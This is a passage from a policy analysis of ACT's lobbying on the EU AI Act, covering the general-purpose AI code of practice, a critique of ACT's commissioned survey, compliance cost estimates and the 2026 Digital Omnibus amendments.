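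The Commission's test is also less demanding than ACT's own classification. ACT's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) sets out who should do what in the AI supply chain, and ACT urged the Commission in its May submission to align with it. The framework defines a foundation model developer as someone who "creates or modifies" a large model, with no minimum amount of change, and ACT expects that developer to assess the model's bias and safety problems. Taken literally, this would give the accounting firm more to do than the guidelines would. ACT probably did not intend that, since in the same document it wants requirements on small firms to be based on demonstrated harms.

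### Trade secrets, training data and copyright

ACT wanted clearer limits on what developers must reveal. The draft documentation form covered topics such as training data and model design, and ACT asked for instructions on what a firm could redact. It also wanted to know who would judge a claim of trade secrecy and whether competitors could obtain information given to the AI Office, because these questions are important for a start-up whose main asset is its dataset.

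Most small firms, however, are customers of model developers and can be hurt by developers' secrecy. In November 2024 ACT wanted developers to tell these customers enough to judge a model's quality and performance. By May 2025 it was recommending that developers share only what was strictly necessary, and asking when they could withhold how they collect and select data. A firm building a hiring tool would need that information to check the tool for bias. The Commission's FAQ lists the origin and selection of training data among the things developers must explain to such firms.

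ACT made a related complaint that the draft code did not explain how detailed the public summary of training content had to be. Article 56 of the Act lists the level of detail among the code's subjects, so the complaint had a legal basis. The AI Office chose to address it in a separate template.

ACT feared that small developers would follow the code and wrongly assume they were safe from copyright lawsuits. It asked for an explicit warning that following the code does not prove compliance with copyright law, which only courts can decide. The Commission now describes the copyright chapter as a way to meet the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy, which is close to the narrower aim ACT had proposed.

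### Safety requests

ACT's safety requests went beyond paperwork for small firms. It called forecasts of future AI capabilities "inherently speculative and unreliable" and asked the drafters to remove them. It also said that outside evaluations should be optional unless a developer lacked its own expertise, in which case they should be compulsory. That exception would work against SMEs, because a small laboratory without its own safety team would have to pay for outside testers that a large one could avoid.

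ACT also objected to "loss of control", the risk that people become unable to direct or stop an AI system. It found the category vague and thought it drew on speculative stories about human extinction. It asked whether self-driving cars, or a language model that leaks private data, would count. Asking for a clear definition is reasonable, but the request to concentrate on harms backed by evidence works best when the harms are small enough that developers can learn from them after they happen. Developers have to test for rare and very large harms before there is any record of damage. The European Commission still lists loss of control among the systemic risks.

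The final code rejected most of ACT's requests in this area:

| ACT's request, May 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Remove capability forecasts | Developers must estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, but may give ranges or probabilities |
| Avoid rigid risk tiers | Tiers remain, though developers may use other criteria for some risks |
| Make outside evaluations optional | A developer that uses no outside evaluator before release must show that it meets set conditions |
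| Keep reviews after release voluntary | Developers must give outside evaluators free access, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe |
| Flexible deadlines for reporting incidents | A first report is normally due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Using ranges partly answers ACT's objection that forecasts create false confidence. A developer that expects a dangerous capability in one to three years can state that range and prepare its security before the model exists.

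### Should duties depend on a company's size?

In November 2024, ACT asked regulators to accept "tiered compliance based on organizational size and model risk". In its May submission, ACT again asked for lighter compliance for SMEs, but it also objected to "heavier obligations on large developers". It argued that size does not necessarily make a model risky and that many SMEs build on large companies' products. On copyright, it questioned the need for a recital on simpler compliance for SMEs, saying it was "unclear why obligations should differ based on provider size".

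These positions are compatible if duties depend on risk and the amount of paperwork depends on the firm's capacity. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small firm builds it, and a photographer loses as much when a start-up copies her work as when Google does, but the small firm could still fill in a shorter form. ACT is also right that small firms depend on large ones. If new duties lead a developer to raise prices or release a model late in Europe, the app makers that rely on it will suffer. ACT's *Consultation on AI in the Context of DMA Review* (2025) made the same argument against extending the Digital Markets Act to AI as such, using the example of a small firm that ends up paying more for AI translation or customer support.

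But the heaviest duties in the code depend on how capable a model is, not on company size, and the safety chapter's allowances for size only make compliance easier for smaller firms. Large developers bear most of the burden because they train most of the biggest models. Relieving them would shift the work to customers with less information, as DIGITAL SME had warned in 2022. One developer's test can serve thousands of app makers. In 2024, ACT endorsed the principle that those best able to reduce a risk should do so, which supports this arrangement.

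ACT did not estimate how much of a large developer's compliance cost would be passed on to customers. Without that estimate, its objection to heavier duties for large developers is unconvincing except on copyright, where the harm to the rights holder is the same whatever the developer's size. The objection is also the part of the submission that most clearly suits sponsors such as Apple and Amazon.

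*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's page on the code, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also listed xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor Apple, ACT's main funder in 2020, was on the list. Euronews reported that Meta had announced it would not sign, saying the code restricted innovation. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

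Apple had also stayed out of the AI Pact, an earlier voluntary scheme, when it began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among over 100 companies*. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reports that CCIA Europe, which represents Apple among others, called the final code disproportionate. Apple's decision not to sign the code is consistent with ACT's criticism of it, but Amazon signed despite that criticism, and no public evidence connects Apple's decision with ACT's submission.

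## 2025 to 2026: the call for a pause and the amended law

At the start of 2025, ACT still wanted the AI Act to go ahead on schedule. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short policy paper from early that year, ACT supported the law's goals and asked the EU to concentrate on "seamless and successful implementation". It warned that undue complexity would "play into the hands of entrenched incumbents", which can afford to comply more easily than small firms. Companies that join the AI Pact promise to follow parts of the Act early, and ACT said small firms could not tell how those promises related to their legal duties. In a letter on ACT's website, 19 member companies asked that the Pact and the code of practice remain optional in practice, but neither the paper nor the letter called for a delay.

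In the policy paper, ACT also welcomed the Commission's plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to help people harmed by AI win compensation. ACT wanted the EU to make the AI Act work before adding more rules. That is reasonable, but without the directive, claims that depend on a developer's fault stay mainly under national law, whereas in 2020 ACT had wanted a common European framework.

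By June, ACT wanted to change the Act itself. The Commission was consulting on its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more businesses and public bodies to use AI. In its *Feedback to the European Commission regarding its Apply AI Strategy* (2025), ACT asked for simpler conformity assessments, less documentation and SME exemptions, "such as delayed compliance timelines". It argued that compliance costs could deter small firms from investing in AI, but gave no figures. It also feared that 27 national sandbox designs would give firms unequal access, and asked for EU-level guidance, a shared framework and a way for firms to take part across borders.

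### The call for a pause

ACT's earliest known call for a general pause is dated 14 October 2025. Its *Feedback to the European Commission regarding the Consultation on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) urged the Commission to consider pausing the Act's obligations until the rules were "clear and stabilised". It cited a two-year "stop-the-clock" proposal from the AI Champions Initiative, a campaign by European companies.

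The main argument for a pause was that the technical standards were late. EU law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard meets the matching legal requirement. Without standards, a five-person company with a hiring tool has to decide for itself what counts as good enough data or accuracy, and hope that the regulator agrees. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards, most of them not due until the end of 2025 or early 2026, and estimated that a firm needs 6 to 12 months to implement one. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, so the case for delaying them was strong.

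ACT did not limit its request for a pause to the rules on high-risk systems. The case for pausing the rest of the Act was weaker, because the first bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied and the Commission had published guidance on both.

ACT also wanted a single EU portal for reports under all digital laws. If hackers steal patient data from a small health app, its developer may have to notify several authorities within 24 or 72 hours, on different forms. ACT wanted one report to satisfy them all, with common deadlines and legal protection for firms that report in good faith. In its *Feedback to the European Commission regarding its Digital Fitness Check* (2026), ACT explained that the same AI system may need separate risk assessments under the GDPR and the AI Act, and proposed harmonising the documentation so that firms could reuse it.

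ACT (2026) repeated the call for a pause in its booklet of priorities for the year. But ACT's February *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) took a narrower position, supporting the Commission's proposal to link the start of high-risk duties to the availability of standards.

### The survey of small technology firms

The position paper cited a survey that ACT had commissioned from TechnoMetrica, an American polling company. For *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), TechnoMetrica questioned 557 owners and senior managers of technology firms online between 26 August and 7 September 2025. There were 123 respondents in the UK, 118 in Germany, 110 in France and 206 in nine other EU countries. Their firms had up to 250 staff and less than $35 million in revenue. A parallel US survey brought the total number of respondents above 1,000.

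The questions covered firms' use of AI, their spending, their access to new tools and their views on regulation. The main European results were:

- 50% actively used AI, compared with 62% in the US survey.
- 60% said they got AI tools later than firms in the US or other regions, though most of these called the delay minor.
- 59% of developers said regulation had delayed their products, and 35% had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules.
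- 61% expected regulation to speed up the adoption of AI, while 16% expected it to slow adoption.
- 59% thought additional regulation would strengthen innovation, and 82% were at least somewhat confident that they could comply.

ACT's executive summary leaves out the last two results, which do not fit its argument that regulation is holding Europe back. Its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, said that 76% of respondents felt regulation affected adoption "at least moderately". TechnoMetrica's figures show 52%. The 76% includes the 24% who reported only a slight effect.

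ACT's most striking number is an average loss of $109,000 to $375,000 a year per European firm (€94,000 to €322,000) from delayed AI models and launches. The larger part is savings that firms supposedly missed because they got AI tools late. ACT started with $1.75 million in operating costs and multiplied it by four shares:

- 85% of firms save money with AI
- 60% face delays
- 50% of savings depend on the delayed models
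- 70% of the loss remains after workarounds.

That gives about $312,000 for a year's delay. But the calculation leaves out how much AI saves. The median saving in the survey was 8.9% of costs, which would reduce the $312,000 to about $28,000. For a three-month delay, the figure would fall from $78,000 to about $7,000.

Adding back ACT's estimate of lost revenue brings the total to roughly $38,000 to $90,000. Even that is probably too high. ACT reported that 29% of firms had lost clients or opportunities and applied that share to its whole sample, but the figure seems to cover only firms that faced delays. TechRound's *Experts Comment* nevertheless repeated the original estimate as a loss from legal uncertainty. Frazier and Dufault (2025) also discussed the survey on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. Graham Dufault is ACT's general counsel.

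A survey paid for by a lobby group can still be good evidence of what its respondents think, especially when they disagree with the group, but it is poor evidence of what caused their delays. TechnoMetrica recruited respondents from online panels, not a random sample of firms, and the AI Act's high-risk duties had not started at the time of the survey. One ACT member quoted in the summary complained about late access to Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring, but Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay.

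### What compliance might cost

The survey also asked how much firms expected to spend on complying with AI rules. The largest group, 43%, expected to spend $5,000 to $25,000 a year or 50 to 200 staff hours. Another 26% expected to spend up to $100,000, and only 5% expected to spend more.

*Making digital regulation work* gives a much higher estimate, starting at about €200,000 a year for SMEs that comply through the standards. The article is independent of ACT but not neutral, since it also called for a delay of at least 12 months. Both sets of figures can be right, because the higher one is for firms with high-risk systems, which most of the survey's respondents probably do not make.

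Official estimates of compliance costs also vary. ACT says Commission assessments put the cost for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros, while *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The difference may depend on whether a firm already has a quality management system or must build one.

The number of firms that will face these costs is also disputed. According to the Irish government's SME test of the Act, the Commission concluded in 2021 that most SMEs would not be affected. It had assumed that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. An earlier survey of more than 100 AI start-ups, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarised, suggested at least 33%. Start-ups that specialise in AI are more likely than ordinary app makers to build high-risk systems, so the Commission's estimate is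 a better guide for most of ACT's members.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blamed late standards and slow preparation by national authorities for a heavier burden than they had expected. ACT had given much the same reasons.

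But the new dates are fixed. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) compiled during the negotiations, Ireland had called this approach essential for legal certainty. Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start before the standards are ready.

Some of the relief for SMEs now extends to small mid-caps, which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. They get simpler technical documentation, quality management requirements scaled to their size, and priority access to sandboxes. This would also help any ACT member too large to count as an SME in the EU. ACT says it is a change it "pushed for directly". But ACT's October 2025 submission did not ask for it, and ACT did not clearly support it in public until February, after the Commission had proposed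 it.

The law also creates an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps, and allows more real-world testing outside sandboxes. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up national sandboxes, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so a small firm may have only four months to use a new one before the Annex III duties begin.

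The most important new restriction is the ban on "nudifier" apps, which make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for either purpose, or by selling an ordinary image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it. Small makers of photo apps therefore need to check their filters even if they never intended this use. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for one of these purposes.

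ACT supported the ban in a letter to negotiators dated 5 May 2026, *Ensuring the adoption of the AI and Digital Omnibus deliver real simplification*. By then, Parliament and the Council already broadly agreed on the ban. The table compares ACT's main requests with the result.

| ACT's request | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the Act's obligations, citing a two-year proposal (October 2025) | Annex III duties start 16 months later; bans and GPAI duties continue | Partly met |
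| No high-risk duties before standards and guidance exist (May 2026) | Later but fixed dates | Partly met |
| Exemptions or lighter duties for SMEs (June 2025) | Simpler documentation and quality systems, but no general exemption | Partly met |
| Extend SME relief to small mid-caps (February 2026) | Extended in several areas | Met |
| EU-level sandbox framework and cross-border access (June 2025) | EU-level sandbox, with entry rules still unclear | Partly met |
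| Softer duty to train staff in AI (February 2026) | Firms must support AI literacy but need not guarantee a level | Met |
| Clearer right to use sensitive data to check for bias (October 2025) | Legal basis extended to more providers and deployers, with safeguards | Met |
| Move AI rules for regulated products into sector laws (May 2026) | Done for machinery; the Commission can limit overlaps for other products | Partly met |
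| Until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to AI content (May 2026) | Until 2 December 2026, for older systems only | Partly met |
| Clear split between the AI Office and national authorities (May 2026) | Text lists the cases that stay with national authorities | Met |
| Ban on nudifier apps (May 2026) | Adopted | Met |
| One portal for reports under all digital laws (October 2025) | Not in this law | Not met |
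| Harmonised documents across digital laws (October 2025) | No common set of documents | Not met |
| Relief from GPAI duties (listed by ACT in August 2026) | No change | Not met |

The portal could still be created through a separate bill, which Parliament and the Council were negotiating in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But the EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, lists five laws that the portal would cover, and the AI Act is not among them.

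ACT complained that members who build "on or with foundation models" got no extra time under the GPAI rules. Most of these members have no duties under those rules, so extra time would have helped large developers, including some of ACT's sponsors, more than a typical app maker.

### Too far or not far enough?

Many others also wanted a delay, which makes it hard to credit ACT with the result. They included the AI Champions Initiative and the European AI Forum, another group that speaks for AI companies. In *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies*, the Forum said the Commission's proposal contained many of its requests, including a delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems.

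Opponents had organised before ACT published its call. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that 43 associations urged the Commission on 9 July 2025 not to delay or reopen the Act. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. The civil liberties group Liberties said in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that calls to stop the clock "must be rejected out of hand". After the proposal appeared, a critic quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) warned that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it.

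This objection is weaker because the standards are late, and duties that firms do not know how to meet may protect people poorly. But for 16 more months, a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool will have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, without the checks that the AI Act would have required before the tool was sold.

The Commission had proposed that providers no longer have to register listed systems that they judge not to be high-risk. EU data protection authorities advised against this because it would weaken accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The final law keeps the registration requirement but simplifies it.

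Other critics thought the changes were too small. CCIA Europe welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" action, including a higher computing threshold for models with systemic risk. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that the EU had only gained time. ACT similarly said in August that a later deadline does not reduce the cost of compliance. ACT's claim is largely true of high-risk systems. The simpler paperwork will save some money, but a hiring tool, for example, will still need risk management, good data and human oversight.

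### What applies in December 2026

An app maker that sells in the EU now has to follow these parts of the Act:

- **Bans:** eight have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on nudifier apps and child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.
- **General-purpose models:** duties for their providers have applied since August 2025.
- **Transparency:** since 2 August 2026, firms have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and disclose deepfakes. New systems that generate content have had to mark it in machine-readable form since the same date, and older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).
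- **AI literacy:** firms must take measures to help staff understand the AI they use.

The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the new ban until 8 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple's App Store and Google Play what they do to keep nudifier apps away from users. Those questions fall under the Digital Services Act, so the stores may have to act against such apps under that law, while the apps' developers face fines under the AI Act.
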